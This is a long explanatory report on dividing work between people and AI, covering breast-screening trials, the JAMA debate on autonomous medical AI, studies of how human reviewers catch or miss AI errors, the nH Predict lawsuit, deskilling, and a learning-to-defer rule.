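The largest randomised trials of AI in medicine involve images rather than written cases. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need both readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

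In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. About 90 per cent of examinations needed only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

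The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) focuses on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the last screening found nothing. Many interval cancers would suggest that the faster method had missed tumours. The detection figures below come from a review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), and the number of readings comes from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

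| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with no rise in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also presents the fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, as a benefit. That fall could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did, but the true figure could lie between 35 per cent fewer interval cancers and 18 per cent more.

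The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have harmed the woman. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round would probably have caught some of the remaining 1.2, and finding those earlier is a real gain. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

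Large screening programmes outside Sweden also detected more cancers with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced. This evidence is weaker because the women were not randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The German study also counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists had used the AI, and radiologists may use it more on some images than on others.

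A radiologist looked at every image in the MASAI trial. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can usually do the work of two without it, but it can't show what that radiologist added because it didn't test AI alone. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, told ScienceBlog that the study doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader. That trial also keeps a human first reader.

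### Images that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial went further and let AI clear images by itself. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of reading examinations from the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI method, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classed those scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a human reading them, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

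OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed figures:

| | AI method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no radiologist read | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers that only this method found | 54 | 24 |
| Women called back for more tests | 5.5% | 4.8% |

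The AI method found more cancers with 64 per cent fewer readings, but it recalled too many women to meet the trial's target. It missed 24 cancers that the standard method found. Of these, 11 were in images that the AI had cleared, and 13 were in images that two radiologists had read with AI support. More than half of the misses were therefore in images that people had read, although the human readers had fewer and riskier examinations to assess.

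Radiologists in the trial also read those 11 women's images using the standard method, and found the cancers. A clinic that used only the AI method would have given the women an all-clear. Eleven cancers in 19,917 cleared examinations is about one in 1,800. The true rate may be higher, because both methods may have missed other cancers.

The Spanish method is AI-only for nearly two thirds of the women and collaborative for the rest. To learn what the radiologists add, we would need to compare the whole arrangement with AI that decides every case. An older study did this with stored images, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*:

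| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI clears normal images and helps the radiologist with the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The combination did better than either the radiologist or the AI alone, so this is synergy. The pooled experiments would lead us to expect this, since the radiologist alone was better than the AI alone. However, the comparison was calculated from past images and didn't affect any woman's treatment.

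That human advantage may be disappearing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist's reading of 115,973 British mammograms. The AI had higher sensitivity than the radiologist (54.1 against 43.7 per cent) and slightly lower specificity (94.3 against 95.2 per cent). Both sensitivities are lower than MASAI's because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted many cancers that appeared long after screening. In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD study ran commercial AI alongside radiologists on new patients, and AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the AI performed about as well as two readers.

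When Google's system ran on newly taken images at 12 sites, though, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which it flagged a mammogram. Even if a screening service no longer had people read each mammogram, it might still need them to notice such a change in the images.

Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system checked 900 diabetic patients for damage to the retina, with no specialist reviewing its readings. It found 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of healthy patients, which met the targets agreed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. This shows that AI-only screening can be good enough for a narrow task, but not that it is best, because the trial had no group in which a doctor worked with the AI.

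### The dispute in *JAMA*

In August 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published an essay containing a forecast based on these findings. Its authors were Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former White House health policy adviser, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an extract from the essay, names five "cognitive" tasks at which generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

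The essay then argues that when AI is consistently better than people at a task, AI alone does better than a human-AI team. Doctors who correct the AI are therefore likely to make care worse. The gap should widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills they no longer practise. The essay predicts that by 2030 AI will be ready to work by itself on such tasks in at least some areas of medicine.

Two of the essay's four authors have a large financial interest in this future. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Curai would presumably save money if regulators and insurers accepted care without that team. The American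 Medical Association (AMA), the essay's most prominent opponent, represents the doctors whose work is at stake. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, writes that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't determine what it shows.

When Emanuel explained to Southwick the argument about corrections, he used the example of an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The earlier error formula supports his point. In 10,000 decisions, such an AI makes 10 errors. A doctor who catches 40 per cent of them corrects four, but she makes the overall result worse if she also spoils five of the 9,990 correct decisions. To do better than the AI alone, she could spoil no more than three, and hardly any reviewer could be that careful.

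But the AI in the trials was far less than 99.9 per cent accurate. Of every 100 newly arrived emergency patients, o1 misdiagnosed about 33. A doctor with the same catch rate would correct 13 of these errors, so she would do harm overall only if she changed more than 13 of the 67 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. (This ignores cases where a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another.) Whether human correction helps at today's error rates depends on how often doctors override correct diagnoses, which the emergency experiment didn't measure.

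When AI alone beats the doctor, it also beats the team on average, but experiments vary widely and this doesn't always hold. In the trial of treatment decisions, doctors with the chatbot came within a point of the chatbot alone, and in the 70-doctor trial one group came within two points of the AI. These results don't show that doctors improved on the AI or that they made its performance appreciably worse.

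### The replies

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected to the essay's idea of medicine. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That week the AMA also published a framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, that counts human connection and clinical judgement among doctors' lasting responsibilities. According to TecnoAndroid, Whyte also objected that several of the studies behind the essay were unblinded simulations, and that not all of them supported its thesis.

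It is reasonable to ask what patients would want, but that question is about preference more than performance. Patients might answer differently if they knew that the AI made fewer mistakes.

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the essay. He had argued in a book that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will often outperform doctors on a curated set of facts and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to doormen, whose jobs survived the automatic door because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints.

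Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor who makes care less accurate might kill someone. They point out that American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, so current care isn't a safe baseline. Both sides seem to assume that the person who comforts the patient must also have the power to change the diagnosis. A hospital could separate the two jobs by having a doctor or nurse explain the prognosis and find out what the patient wants from treatment, while the AI's diagnosis stands unless new facts come up in the conversation.

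Sumant Ranji, a doctor who studies the quality of care, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that better processes, such as following guidelines, don't always lead to better outcomes, such as recovery. Hospitals learned this over decades of improving processes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI advice improved how staff documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce the number of failed treatments.

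The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, so it doesn't refute the prediction about AI alone. If anything, it is a reason for both sides to be cautious. A higher score on written cases doesn't prove that patients would benefit from AI-only care or from a doctor with a chatbot.

### From written cases to patients

In a written case, someone has already done much of the work by questioning and examining the patient and deciding which facts to record. Everett and colleagues list this as a limitation of their trial, and add that language models may have an advantage because their training often includes cases in the same format.

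Part of the dispute is whether AI can do that earlier work. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which chatbots were much worse at diagnosis when ordinary people described the symptoms than when the chatbots received the full written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the participants weren't ill but were relaying symptoms from a script, and that one reduced "the worst headache of their life" to a bad headache. The criticism is fair, although frightened or confused patients can also leave out important details.

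Their own counter-evidence has a similar weakness. In a trial of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, expert doctors judged that it drew out a patient's complaints well in 97 per cent of conversations, against 50 per cent for human doctors. But the patients were actors, and the doctors had to use text chat, which they weren't used to.

The best evidence that AI alone does better comes from Zeltzer and colleagues, who studied 461 online visits by real patients. AI questioned each patient and recommended a treatment, then a doctor with access to that recommendation saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations above the doctors'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that these were simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21 per cent of cases. A clinic using only this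 AI would have had no recommendation for those patients. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the doctors may not have read them.

Average scores can also hide dangerous advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test that uses 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The AI models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and a model's results on other medical tests only moderately predicted its safety. These findings support having some kind of check, but none of the four trials of doctors with AI was large enough to show whether doctors reliably stop the worst advice.

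The written cases are still good evidence that a current language model will often reason better than a doctor once the facts are on the page, and that giving the doctor access to the model doesn't ensure that the patient benefits. They don't show whether a hospital's patients would live longer without the doctor. The hospital would need to compare what happens to patients under AI alone and under a doctor with AI.

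Emanuel concedes that few studies have taken place in real clinics, and blames the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment. The Spanish screening trial partly gets around this because AI and doctors can judge the same patients side by side while the doctors' judgement still counts. This protects the patients, but it also means the trial can't show what happens to a woman when the AI misses her cancer and nobody else has looked for it.

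## When do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors, and when do they miss them?

The trials with doctors were too small to show whether a person stops an AI system's worst advice. To test this, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong and how reviewers responded. A software fault at an American child-welfare hotline provided both pieces of information.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

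Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Its staff decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses hundreds of items of administrative data, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal records, to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child ending up in care is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

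After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed scores that were too low or too high, though most were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied 11,802 calls from before and after the launch in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff saw and what they did.

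Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they investigated more of the riskier ones. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Yet their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the scores shown on the screen.

| What the screen showed | Share of calls that staff investigated |
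|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Mandatory label, all calls | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated calls with exaggerated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. They dismissed 43 per cent of the calls that were given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all calls that carried it. People who fear leaving a child in danger may look harder for reasons to investigate than for reasons not to. Judges in Maryland leaned the other way, according to a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

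The investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for their corrections. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15 per cent of the others.

Staff could do this because they had more information than the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the same administrative records the tool used, where the correct history still appeared even if the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing staff only the score may have helped too, because a summary of the tool's inputs might have discouraged them from opening the records.

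On the other hand, they suggest that such a summary might have led staff to discover the fault. Staff seem to have corrected individual calls without realising that the software was broken, and they may not have thought of this as correcting anything. Someone who listens to a worrying call and reads a long case history will often reach the decision that a correct score would have supported, whatever score the screen shows.

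The "correct" score is also only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs. It could still be wrong about the child, and the county never expected staff to follow it every time. Staff might have dismissed a mandatory label because of a recent investigation of the same family, for example, so the 43 per cent is not exactly the share of errors they caught.

### Automation bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker makes an error of commission if she refuses the holiday-pay claim on the system's recommendation even though the employer's letter in the file explains the payment.

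Researchers can test whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors by planting some. In 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered recommendations.

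If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors given bad advice scored about 23 points lower on those cases than the other doctors. Training evidently didn't fully protect them from bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that they did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other doctors.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms accompanied by suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 suggestions were wrong.

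| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Subtracting the middle column from 100 gives the false override rate, which was 18 to 20 per cent in every group. The earlier error formula implies that the very experienced radiologists would improve on the AI only if it was wrong more than 28 per cent of the time. It was wrong 30 per cent of the time in the experiment, so they did slightly better than the AI alone. The inexperienced radiologists would improve on it only if it was wrong about half the time. There were only five very experienced radiologists, so their figures are rough, but experience seems to have helped mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

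People can also err by ignoring good advice, which researchers call "algorithm aversion". According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, studies of automation bias have mostly concerned diagnosis, as in a cockpit or a clinic, where a person could in principle establish the facts. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly concerned forecasts of what people will do, where every method is sometimes wrong and users lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Warning staff about automation bias could therefore lead them to wrongly override the system more often, particularly if their job is to forecast.

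### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer. A caseworker who reads the AI's recommendation to "refuse" before opening the file may look for undeclared income and see an odd payment as confirmation that the recommendation is right.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested how the timing of an AI's findings affected 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw the findings immediately, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They had apparently anchored on their own answers rather than the AI's.

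Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer can therefore lead them to catch more of its errors and also to override more of its correct answers. The AI in the trial with 70 doctors was usually right, which may help explain why doctors who saw its analysis first scored slightly higher than those who saw it after making their own assessment.

### Rare errors and overload

As an AI system improves, its reviewers find errors less often, and people are bad at finding what they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

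In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced much of this to a change in what people expect. When targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" more readily, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. The earlier calculation assumed that the caseworker's habits would stay the same as the AI improved. At an error rate of 5 per cent, she corrected 200 decisions in 10,000 and made 285 correct ones wrong. If she instead comes to expect correct recommendations, and her catch rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent and her false override rate from 3 to 1 per cent, she corrects 150 decisions and makes 95 correct ones wrong. The office then makes fewer errors overall, although she misses more of the AI's errors.

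People are more likely to miss an automated system's errors when they have other tasks to do at the same time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers operate a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that dealt with engine faults but sometimes failed to. They missed many more of its failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Other volunteers, who only had to monitor the engine system, detected its failures well. The additional tasks seem to have drawn attention away from the automated system because it appeared to need less supervision.

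A benefits office recreates those conditions when it automates the easy claims and gives its caseworkers more files to fill the time saved. People who approve an AI agent's actions all day face a similar problem.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

Some errors are hard to recognise because no single decision looks wrong. If an AI system slightly favours men, each man it recommends may still be a reasonable choice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct such a bias.

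The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

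Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The human resources staff earned money according to how many sums their chosen applicant had solved, and the bankers according to how much theirs had repaid. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

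The professionals were equally reluctant to follow the fair AI and the discriminatory AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI's recommendations.

This limited influence was still enough to change who got chosen:

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
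| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No significant preference | Bias not reduced |
| Discriminatory AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Before making any choices, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These prejudices affected their choices just as much with either AI, including the fair one, as without AI.

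The 13 professionals who had follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in the Commission's summary that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results show that oversight was not enough, since women did worse when professionals used the discriminatory AI than when they used none. However, Gaudeul and colleagues compared the teams with people alone, not with the AI alone. Because the professionals often ignored the AI, they probably passed on only part of its bias, so applicants might have fared even worse if the AI had decided alone.

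The set-up also gave the professionals little chance to do well. They earned nothing for being fair, and they saw only the facts that the generic AI had already used, which is a 100 per cent overlap in the overlap model. The professionals thought their strength was judging softer qualities and an applicant's particular situation, which they could not do in the experiment.

### nH Predict

An employer can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI system. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with about six million others in a database. It belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth manages nursing-home care for several insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people.

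What is publicly known about the tool's use comes largely from 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, which appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained internal documents showing the target set for case managers, the therapists and nurses who follow each patient. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the tool predicted. In 2023, the margin shrank to less than 1 per cent.

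The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined. One case manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients at the time, and as many as 40 in a recent week. The tool predicted 17 days for one of them, a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the 1 per cent margin would have allowed about four and a half extra days in total, unless some patients left early.

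Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. When patients appealed, managers reportedly asked case managers what they could have done to get the patients out on time. Doctors employed by naviHealth made the final decision to stop payment, but in 2021 a supervisor told staff that one of these doctors wasn't necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. Several former employees found the tool useful and objected only to how the company applied it.

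UnitedHealth Group rejects this account. It told STAT that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, as it calls these staff, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says that only its roughly 122 doctors can refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

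The two accounts are largely compatible. The company states in its own filing that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's need for care. So the estimate can influence when someone considers ending a patient's stay, even if a doctor makes the decision. If the former employees are right about the target, it discouraged coordinators from letting patients stay, the only decision they could make alone. In that case, a doctor could have signed every refusal, as the company says, while the coordinators, who knew the patients best, had reason not to argue for them.

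A lawsuit that patients and their families filed in Minnesota in November 2023 goes further, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because its price included a review they didn't get. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90 per cent error rate often reported for the tool is the complaint's figure for the share of challenged refusals that patients overturned. The complaint also says that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. As with YouTube's videos, the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate for all decisions.

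In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court won't decide whether the refusals were medically right. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the patients' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those documents should include information on how the company built the tool and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors.

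In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations again in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the patients' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. No court has yet ruled on whether the tool replaced the doctors.

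### The ironies of automation

The hotline staff knew their job before the tool arrived. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, explained why that matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

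Monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails are both harder than they sound. Drawing on earlier research, Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can't watch a screen for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An operator also can't easily check decisions that a computer makes faster and from more information than she can handle. At best she can judge whether the result looks acceptable. When she has to take over, the situation is probably unusual, so she needs more skill than before, yet she has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

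She also warned that the first generation of operators relies on skills learned under manual control, which later generations will not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise ask whether someone who joined the hotline after 2016, and had always had a score to look at, would be as good at spotting a wrong one.

Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various kinds of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even though they seldom did so at work. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed, and reviewing an AI system's output consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

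The best-known medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels with a camera at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compares how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

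| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI had made doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

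The last row is a reason for caution because AI usually raises detection, but here doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same centres had before they had AI. Something else may also have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or the new patients healthier. The study adjusted for some differences between patients, but it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes thousands of examinations to build. The doctors may have got used to the highlights, in which case their old detection rate might soon return if the AI were removed.

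If the decline in unaided performance is real, it also makes later comparisons between people and AI less reliable. A hospital that tests its doctors without AI after they have used it for years might conclude that they add nothing, even though they could have added something at the start.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The hotline, the hiring and lending experiment, and naviHealth differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can only suggest which conditions matter. The last column is based on the former employees' account, which the company disputes.

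| | Hotline | Hiring and lending experiment | naviHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call itself and the full records | None beyond what the generic AI used | Contact with patients and their carers |
| Time | Enough to look things up | No reported pressure | 27 to 40 patients each |
| Authority | Supervisor's approval needed to dismiss the highest scores | Complete | Could extend care on paper, but met resistance |
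| Feedback | Outcomes known only for investigated calls | None | Monthly figures on closeness to the estimate |
| Incentives | No reported reward for agreeing with the tool | Pay for performance, none for fairness | Discipline for missing the target |

The authority to overrule an AI seems to achieve little by itself. The professionals in the experiment could overrule the AI with a click and constantly did, but they had no information of their own and replaced its bias with theirs. The hotline staff had less freedom because they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the most serious warnings, yet they dismissed many of the mistaken ones.

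Information isn't enough either. naviHealth's staff met patients and could see who was too ill to go home. If their account is accurate, they could often tell when the estimate was wrong but lacked the time and freedom to act on it, so training on automation bias would not have helped them.

Feedback is the weakest point even at the hotline. When staff dismiss a call, nobody visits the family, so staff may never learn that they were wrong unless someone calls again. Caseworkers at the benefits office may also never learn of their mistakes when claimants don't appeal. Feedback can also encourage errors. If a caseworker receives a monthly figure showing how closely she has followed the system's recommendations, she is rewarded for agreeing with its mistakes.

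Researchers could test which of these conditions matters most by changing one at a time in a real workplace and planting some wrong outputs, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically do this with reports of child abuse. Better information on why reviewers succeed will probably have to come from lower-stakes work, or from organisations that, like Allegheny County, let researchers study their faults. How an office can build these conditions into its daily work depends on how it divides that work between people and AI.

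## How should work be divided between people and AI?

If the AI settled four out of five claims alone, the caseworker who had 45 seconds per letter would have almost four minutes for each remaining claim, enough for a short call to an employer. How much this helps claimants depends on which claims reach her.

### Sending each case to the better judge

Under deferral, the AI system decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show which rule produces the fewest errors. The system should pass a case to the person if:

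chance that the person is right on this case ≥ chance that the AI's best answer is right on this case

The rule compares the two on each case, so a person who is worse than the AI overall can still be the better judge of some claims. Take 1,000 claims at the benefits office, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard because the records conflict. As in the earlier example, caseworkers alone get 70 per cent right and the AI alone gets 85 per cent right. Suppose the correct decisions break down like this:

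| | Easy claims (800) | Hard claims (200) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 700 |
| AI alone | 740 (92.5%) | 110 (55%) | 850 |
| AI decides easy claims, caseworkers decide hard ones | 740 | 140 | 880 |

Routing gets 30 more claims right than the AI alone and 180 more than the caseworkers alone, and the caseworkers now see only a fifth of the files. If their time is scarce, the office can add a penalty for each referral, as Mozannar and Sontag allow. The caseworkers' advantage on hard claims is 15 percentage points, so with a penalty larger than that, the AI handles every claim.

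### How a system learns when to defer

No office knows these probabilities in advance. Mozannar and Sontag's method estimates them from past cases for which the office has both the correct answer and the person's decision. It adds one more option, "defer", to the answers the AI can already give. The AI divides a total score of 1 among all the options and picks the one with the highest score. During training, the penalty for each past case is:

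−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "defer"), where the second term counts only if the person was right

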